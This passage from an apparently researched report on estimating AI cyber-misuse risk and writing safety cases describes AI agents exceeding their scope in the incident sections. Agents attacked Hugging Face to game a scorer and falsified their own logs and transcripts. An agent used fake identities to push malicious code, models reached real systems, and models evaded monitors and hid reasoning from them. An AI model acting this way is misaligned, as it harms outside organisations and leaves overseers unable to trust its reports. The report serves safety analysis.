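The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different views. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical ability, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that such exercises were too tidy to represent real malware development and that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. More exercise scores would not have settled the disagreement, because both groups had the same scores.

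Discussion also brought group members' estimates closer together. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A raised an estimate from 40 to 55 percent after hearing two colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60. The final answers may therefore reflect closer to two independent opinions than five. Discussion can correct mistakes too. For example, one expert lowered an estimate for the easiest exercise from 75 to 30 percent.

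The experts asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise once or every time. They had been making slightly different assumptions about such points. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each harder exercise. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this kind would not help, and recommended uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model.

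### Nine models of cyber misuse

SaferAI's larger study covers whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They describe the general approach in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model uses the same product:

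yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first two factors together give the attack rate, so AI can raise the number of attempts in these models, whereas Clymer and colleagues hold that number fixed. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and moving through it. There are up to 14 kinds of step, and the attack fails if any step fails. The modellers estimated the baseline without AI using incident data, government and police sources, security companies and expert review.

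Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set had 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI skill. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After a first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then gave final estimates.

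To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's estimates. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the problem with the Homeland Security formula, where multiplying separate averages of linked factors gave a misleading result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1 percent chance of success, and another expects 10 attempts with a 10 percent chance. Both expect one successful attack, but multiplying the averages, 55 attempts and 5.5 percent, would give about three.

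The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This fits the view that attack rates are harder to estimate than success probabilities, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a probability cannot exceed 1, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit.

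They also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so some gave narrow ranges even when most of their colleagues disagreed with them. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower than it.

For the other eight risk models, the researchers replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity specialists. They could compare the two on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human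 experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Seven of the nine models indicated that the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

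(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for some factor runs from 1 to 100, with 10 most likely. Its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 5 to 17, the mean drops to 11. The estimated risk falls by about half even though the expert thinks AI makes the attackers slightly more effective.

The largest increase was for amateur phishing. That result deserves particular caution because the study measured AI skill with Cybench and a second set of technical exercises, neither of which tests the ability to deceive people.

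All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues suggest that a future version could account for safeguards with a multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets access to the dangerous capability. That multiplier should apply only to the damage that AI adds. Suppose the baseline damage is $10 million a year, unrestricted AI would raise it to $30 million, and a fifth of attackers get past the safeguards. The expected damage is $10 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $14 million a year. Multiplying $30 million by 0.2 would give $6 million, which is less than the damage without AI.

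Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack benefits most from AI, and in showing experts exactly where they disagree.

### Checking the estimates

Nobody has checked the SaferAI estimates against real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a score on hacking exercises to a change in the number or success of attacks. One expert reviewed each baseline and one reviewed all the simulated estimates, but reviewers who start from an existing figure may stay too close to it. Agreement between simulated and human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows whether the human experts are right.

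Barrett and colleagues tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play specialists such as economists and policy analysts. The copies estimated the probability of an event, saw a summary of one another's answers, and repeated this until they roughly agreed, for at most five rounds. The test used 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended.

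On these questions, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events occurred. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 40 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human ones. The questions also had public, definite answers, while many attacks on AI systems may never become known.

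### Probabilities for the claims in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to assess doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. They considered eight ways the argument could fail.

| Doubt | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
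| The model schemes and bypasses fine-tuning | 19% |

The other four estimates were between 62 and 71 percent. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts. When they ran the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points. They consider this consistency an advantage over human experts, but the estimates could be consistent and still wrong, because 50 copies of one model can make the same mistake.

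A developer who has a probability for each basic claim still has to combine them. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three claims, to which they assign probabilities purely for illustration:

- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (0.6);
- the developer revises the safety case within five days (0.9);
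- the developer takes the model offline within one further day (0.8).

If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. The argument also needs supporting assumptions, for instance that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown is representative of a real shutdown. Including these lowers the confidence to about 0.2.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. The three claims have doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the chance that all of them hold is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Once the doubts about the supporting assumptions are included, the total exceeds 1 and the lower limit on confidence is zero. This limit holds whether or not the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say that the method assumes independence.

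The claims are probably related, because the same staff and budget may serve all three tasks. The chance that all three hold could then be as high as 0.6, the probability of the weakest. Even if every expert accepted the individual figures, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 before accounting for the supporting assumptions. Barrett and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the method doubt that it can often produce reliable absolute figures. The method is more practical for finding the weakest claim, which here is the one about detecting attacks.

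That claim also matters for the uplift model, because a developer that promises to respond within a month of identifying a jailbreak needs some confidence that it will identify the jailbreak at all.

### Working back from a threshold

A developer who cannot get a reliable estimate of the attack rate can instead calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant will accept an uplift of at most 0.1D a year. With safeguards, 10 attempts produce an uplift of 0.025D, or 0.0025D each, so the limit is

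0.1D / 0.0025D = 40 attempts a year.

The developer can then ask experts whether more than 40 serious attempts a year are plausible, which is easier to answer than how many to expect. If their ranges run from 2 to 20, the tenfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they run from 2 to 200, the developer needs better safeguards or a better reason to rule out the higher figures.

The limit depends on the other estimates. It falls to 20 attempts if a success would do twice as much damage as the experts thought and the acceptable damage stays the same. If a universal jailbreak stays in circulation all year, each attempt adds 0.0225D and the limit falls to about 4 attempts.

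## Incidents and tests in which the AI system itself acts deliberately

The risk models of Clymer and colleagues and of SaferAI begin with a person who deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. In 2026, developers and testers reported AI agents that attacked outside computer systems without being told to. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, running programs and using the results to decide what to do next.

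### Attacks with no outside attacker

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

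Many of the agents were working on exercises that unintentionally had no solution. They looked for another way to get a passing mark, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. They also adapted to obstacles. For example, they put a lot of work into altering the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

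Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests of its models. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations without permission, News Anyway reports. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a production database. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but Irregular, a company that helps developers test their models, had left the test environment connected by mistake.

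OpenAI (2026) describes a similar incident at Irregular, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Intent is harder to judge in such cases. The model attacked deliberately, but an engineer could reasonably blame the misconfiguration for most of the failure. That explanation does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents knew they were exceeding their task.

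The usual split between threat models for outside attackers and failure rates based on chance leaves out deliberate action by the AI system itself. Chance-based rates ignore the agent's search for another route when the first is blocked. Like a human attacker, an agent that keeps trying can find a gap that random commands would rarely hit.

The developer starts every run of its own system and can record what happens, so it can try to count how often the system attempts something harmful. It has less information of this kind about human attackers.

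### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

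The agents had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given them access to the real internet to download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its permitted scope. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

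If p is the observed share of runs and n the number of runs, Wilson's method gives a 95 percent interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8.0% |
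| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 4.5–14.4% |

The combined rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If it had given all seven an equal number and their individual rates had not changed, the combined rate would have been 3.4 percent.

The intervals also assume independent runs, but these runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run in the table reused an access token that another developer's agent had left behind. As an illustration, if the runs fell into groups of 12 with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the 122 runs would contain about as much information as 122 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) ≈ 38 independent runs. The interval for all seven models would then widen to about 3–21 percent.

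Even the wider interval applies only to runs under the same conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Different tests, different frequencies

AISI then built a simulation based on the recent incidents, in which other language models simulated the responses of the internet and the people on it. The agents could not reach any real system, and the cyber classifiers were again switched off. The agents faced difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In results published on 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain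 attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier in September, reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, compared with 29.2 percent in AISI's later evaluation. The Wilson interval for the first result is 9.5–15.2 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two results probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample of runs, but not for the tester's choice of scenarios and wording. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell from 12 percent to 0.4 percent, or 2 in 500 runs.

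OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in more ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each up to the last step, and had Astra complete that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results as severe, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. One example was using a secret credential without permission. The monitor flagged 73 results as severe for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

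| Frequency | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 29.2% | Completed out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises |
| 8.2% | Runs with an unsanctioned action, across seven models with real internet access |
| 0.4% | Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly |
| 0.063% | Severe flags for GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff |
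| 0.002% | Cases of access to real organisations' systems among the tests Anthropic reviewed |

None of these figures measures how often the behaviour occurs in public use. The last one is also hard to compare with the others because the model may have been unable to reach a real organisation in most of Anthropic's tests. If only 1,000 of the 141,000 tests had been connected to the internet, the three cases would be 0.3 percent of the tests in which the behaviour was possible.

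The replayed coding tasks come closest to ordinary use. If the hypothetical assistant carried out 100,000 similar tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 63 severe flags a day, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 43 to 88. But OpenAI recommends using the result as a signal about internal risk, because outside customers give the model different work.

### When the model recognises a test

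Unlike a pump, a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The highest recent measurement of this recognition comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception and sabotage by AI models. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples. The rate was 41.1 percent at the next setting down, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is well behaved.

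Recognition was less common in the replayed coding tasks, where Astra expressed it in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original staff traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI also asked another model to identify the real record in pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed recognition, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes expressed recognition a less likely explanation for the improvement.

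The possible error is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

In one of Apollo's environments, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, so the measured rate m was 0.17 percent. If Astra recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and falsified no data in those, then r₀, its rate in the remaining runs, is 0.34 percent, only twice the measured rate. If it recognised 99 percent of the runs, r₀ is 17 percent.

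The second case matters because Apollo and OpenAI can count recognition only when a model expresses it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The true value of a could therefore be much higher than 50.6 percent, although nobody has shown that it is.

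Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that no real target existed, the 29.2 percent figure would be weak evidence about how it would treat real targets. But a model can reach that conclusion wrongly. AISI found that in earlier real incidents, before acting outside their scope, other developers' models had incorrectly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

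### Copies of one model

All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so they tend to react similarly to the same situation. They can also influence one another. Only a small percentage of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack on Hugging Face. But METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in.

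A rate per agent can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a developer runs ten experiments with 20,000 agents each. In nine of them nothing happens, and in the tenth, 700 agents discover one another and attack an outside company. The rate is 700 in 200,000, or 0.35 percent per agent. If agents acted independently at that rate, each experiment would almost certainly include an attack, with about 70 agents taking part. But only one of the ten experiments included an attack, and it involved ten times as many agents. A safety case needs both the chance that an incident occurs and its likely size, and neither can be worked out from the average per agent.

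More runs of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the bound for failure-free tests assumes independent draws. A test with 20,000 agents that share a message board may count as little more than one draw.

### How training changes the rates

A new version can behave very differently from the last. OpenAI, Apollo and AISI all compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
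|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an out-of-scope attack in AISI's September simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol on the first four tests and much worse on the last, so a developer could not have predicted Astra's rates by multiplying Sol's five rates by the same factor.

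One possible reason is that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model may finish attacks that its predecessor would have started and failed. Astra may also have learned a general rule in training that covers planted targets but does not reliably cover the situation in AISI's simulation. OpenAI created the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and says that it did not build training exercises specifically to match the test, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

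Astra often asked for permission in that simulation, and Help Net Security reports that the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted only whether the model asked first would have shown an improvement.

OpenAI warns that even a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the planted-target test covers only two services in unusually hard exercises. AISI believes it can extend its method to find more failures related to past incidents, but says that detecting new kinds of failure is an unsolved problem.

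### What incident records show about outside attackers

Records of past incidents are the most obvious source for the number of attacks by people. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises several from Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report. One criminal used Claude to steal data and extort the victims, North Korean workers used it to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies, and a third user with little technical skill built and sold ransomware. These cases show that such misuse happens, and they can correct a threat model that assumed only experts would attempt it.

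These notable cases do not establish a rate. To estimate attempts per year, an analyst needs to know the period over which Anthropic looked and what share of attempts it would have noticed. To estimate the chance of success, the analyst also needs the number of failures. Three successful criminals would mean a success rate of 10 percent if 30 had tried and 0.1 percent if 3,000 had tried, and a collection of notable cases is compatible with either rate.

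Under-reporting is difficult to correct for. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's 2026 disclosure did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. If victims notice one intrusion in three, the true number is three times the number they notice. But with only three cases, the Wilson interval for the share noticed runs from 6 to 79 percent, so the true number could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 16 times the number noticed. AI agents carried out these intrusions during tests, and victims may notice intrusions by human criminals more or less often.

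Testers can miss incidents too. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour through general security monitoring and is now checking earlier evaluations for similar cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. Better logging would raise the number of recorded incidents even if behaviour stayed the same, and an analyst could easily mistake that increase for a rise in the underlying rate.

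Even a complete record would cover only past attackers, which may be less capable than newer ones. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result supports a success probability of at least 78 percent under those conditions, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

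Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no people were defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions favoured the models, so the test does not show that they could break into any well-defended company, but it does show how quickly an old success rate can become useless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

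### Whether a large service can count attempts

However, while terrorism analysts have few events to work with, a popular AI service may receive so many harmful requests that its operator can count them. If 1 in 100,000 of the hypothetical assistant's requests is an attempt at misuse, the operator sees 100 a day and 36,500 a year. If the attempts are independent, the yearly count has a sampling error of only about 1 percent. The operator can also notice within days when a new method spreads, much sooner than an expert panel could revise its estimates.

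This argument works well for common, clumsy attempts. Serious attempts are rarer, but even for these, small numbers are not the main obstacle. If the operator records 20 serious attempts in a year, the 95 percent interval for the underlying rate is about 12 to 31 a year, which is much narrower than the ranges experts often give.

The larger uncertainty is how many attempts the operator missed. If its monitoring catches 10 to 50 percent of serious attempts, 20 recorded attempts mean that 40 to 200 took place. The operator can narrow this range by having testers pose as malicious customers. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 such attempts, the detection rate is about 80 percent and the estimate falls to 25. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to detect as the testers, but the most dangerous ones are probably the best at avoiding detection.

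The case for counting harmful actions is stronger when the AI system itself takes them, because the developer knows how many tasks the system performed. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI's tests found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

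The records can also be unreliable. METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but it could not rule out having missed more extensive cases. To rely on a count from such records, developers have to keep a copy that the agents cannot alter.

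## How published AI safety cases combine the two kinds of failure

A developer may have a failure rate for ordinary use, a red-team result, and a count of its model's harmful actions. It has to draw a single conclusion from all three to decide whether to release the model. Published safety cases and frameworks mostly state that conclusion in words, even when the evidence consists of measured scores.

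### Measured scores and verbal conclusions

*Safety case template for frontier AI* divides its top claim, that there is no unacceptable risk, into increasingly specific claims. One is that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises. Testers can check this claim by counting, but they can't determine whether a risk is unacceptable that way.

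The template uses a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. Linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than the methods have. The template describes its choice as the most "intellectually honest" one available, though one that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the system's benefits, and the template leaves that value judgement to others.

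The template uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. A developer who can show this does not need to know how long the safeguards would hold, because the argument assumes that the attacker has got past them. Accidents matter less too, since a model that cannot write a working attack is unlikely to write one by chance. The developer tests the least demanding scenarios first, such as a technical non-expert using the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice could. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. The argument depends on the tests being representative and on the model not deliberately underperforming.

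It is now hard to argue that the strongest models can't carry out cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into AISI's hardened test network. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that the safeguards work or that the model behaves well, so chance lapses, jailbreaks and deliberate actions by the model all become relevant.

Other early work also states the conclusion in words rather than numbers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no unacceptable risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean a probability of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000.

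Anthropic came closer to asking for a number in its 2024 sketches of safety-case arguments. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear, checkable argument that would ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The sketches don't give such a bound. Anthropic said a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative assessments and could run to hundreds of pages.

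*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers reusable parts that can support either a numerical or a verbal conclusion. The evidence can include statistical reasoning, operating records, expert opinion, and formal methods. The paper also covers cases where there is no reliable standard for the right answer, so the developer argues that the new system is no worse than the existing one.

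Such a comparison is useful for attacks because the unknown number of attempts cancels out if both systems face the same attackers. But small losses in security can build up over several comparisons. If each new version raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent, and testers cannot detect a rise that small, the chance will nearly double after seven versions even though every version passed its comparison.

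*A Structured Approach* also points out that many companies build on a model that another company can change without notice. A failure rate measured last month may therefore describe a model no longer in use.

### OpenAI's plans for training and release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to an earlier stage. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

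The guidelines mainly address deliberate actions by the model. They do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Developers should isolate the model, monitor what it does, and clean up training data and scoring so that training does not reward cheating.

Some of these measures are quantitative. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also have live monitoring with high recall, which is the share of misaligned actions that the monitor catches. A monitor with 99 percent recall misses 10 misaligned actions in a run that contains 1,000, and 1,000 in a run that contains 100,000. Recall is therefore like an attack success rate, because estimating the number of failures from either one also requires the number of attempts.

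In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would improve the statistics considerably, because a developer who records only successful attempts cannot tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one behind strong safeguards.

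OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection that apply from research to public release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as more people gain access. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

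Several layers can give false reassurance if the model can defeat more than one of them in the same way. Suppose three layers each miss 1 harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action 1 time in a million. But suppose 1 training run in 1,000 produces a model that hides its plans, and two of the layers work only by reading those plans. In that run, the whole system misses 1 harmful action in 100. If every run contains the same number of harmful actions, the average chance of a miss across all runs is

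0.999 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 1.1 in 100,000,

eleven times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all the risk comes from the rare run, in which a model that keeps trying would probably get through within a few hundred attempts.

OpenAI has also arranged for outside assessors to examine some of its claims. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It will examine four claims:

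- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use could support a failure rate only together with the claim about detection. Suppose monitors find no attempts in a million independent tasks. If they would catch every attempt, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that attempts occur in fewer than about 3 tasks in a million. If they would catch only half, the limit is about 6 in a million. If the share they would catch is unknown, the developer can't set a limit from these tasks.

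The table compares how four of these documents treat each kind of failure. It also includes OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements.

| Document | Random failure | Outside attack | Deliberate action by the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety case template for frontier AI* | No separate rate; inability makes accidents unlikely | Test scores compared with human skill levels | Left to a separate case on loss of control | No unacceptable risk |
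| *A Structured Approach* | Accepts statistical reasoning and operating records | Accepts red-team evidence | Accepts claims that a model lacks a harmful capability | Acceptably safe in a given context |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Names accidents together with attacks for some weapons | Tiers based on help to attackers | Tiers based on autonomy and ability to evade monitoring | Remaining risk is within acceptable levels |
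| OpenAI, September guidelines | Checks on training data and scoring | Mostly outside the scope, which excludes deployment | Isolation, monitoring and thresholds for test recognition | A full safety case is a long-term aim |
| OpenAI, November account | Monitoring for mistakes | System-level controls as access widens | Isolation, monitoring and red teaming by other models | Combined protections are sufficient |

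### Three forms of top-level claim

A developer could combine everything in one figure for expected harm. Let n be the number of ordinary requests a year, p the chance that one produces a harmful answer by accident, and d the average harm from such an answer. Let N be the number of attacks a year, q the chance that one succeeds, and D the harm from a success. Then

expected yearly harm = n × p × d + N × q × D.

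For the hypothetical assistant with 10 million requests a day, an accident rate of 2 in a billion gives 7.3 harmful answers a year. Most would go to people who had no use for them, so suppose each does a thousandth of the harm of a successful attack. The earlier example of 20 attacks a year gave 0.218 expected breaches. The total is

0.0073D + 0.218D ≈ 0.225D.

If the number of attacks could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the total ranges from 0.029D to 2.19D. Millions more tests of ordinary requests would hardly narrow that range. The total would need another term for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, and the measured rate of those actions has so far varied greatly between tests.

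A single figure is easy to compare with a limit or with the benefits of release, but readers who see only the total can't tell that one term comes from measurement and the other mostly from judgement. The uplift model keeps these inputs visible, but its final figure has the same weakness when quoted alone.

A developer could instead state a failure rate for ordinary use and join it to a conditional claim about attackers:

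- In ordinary use, at most 1 request in a million produces a harmful answer.
- An attacker with an ordinary account and 40 hours to spend has at most a 5 percent chance of success.

Testers can check both claims. About 3 million ordinary requests without a failure would support the claim about ordinary use with 95 percent confidence. The claim about attackers would need 59 testers, as skilled as the attackers, to each work for 40 hours without success. If each method gives a wrong limit at most 1 time in 20, the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most 10 percent. The developer has not estimated the number of breaches per year, so a reviewer can apply their own estimate of the number of attackers.

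When a safety claim is wholly qualitative, such as "this system poses no unacceptable risk", reviewers can take account of evidence that is hard to quantify. They might give less weight to a good test result because the model seemed to recognise the test. But two reviewers can accept the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without discovering that one expects five attackers and the other five hundred. Later events are also less likely to prove a qualitative claim wrong. Ten breaches in a year would discredit a forecast of two, but a developer could still argue that the risk had been acceptable.

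### Adding a failure rate to a 40-hour claim

A failure probability per request and a claim that the system resists attackers for 40 hours have different units. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests a year gives the expected number of failures a year. The 40-hour claim describes one attacker at a stated level of effort, so to convert it to a yearly figure, the developer also needs to know how many attackers there will be and how long they will persist.

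Let w be the share of attacks that last longer than 40 hours. The claim does not cover those attacks, so a cautious developer counts them all as successes:

expected breaches a year ≤ N × [(1 − w) × q + w].

With 20 attacks, a 5 percent chance of success within 40 hours, and a tenth of attackers who continue for longer, the limit is

20 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 2.9 breaches a year.

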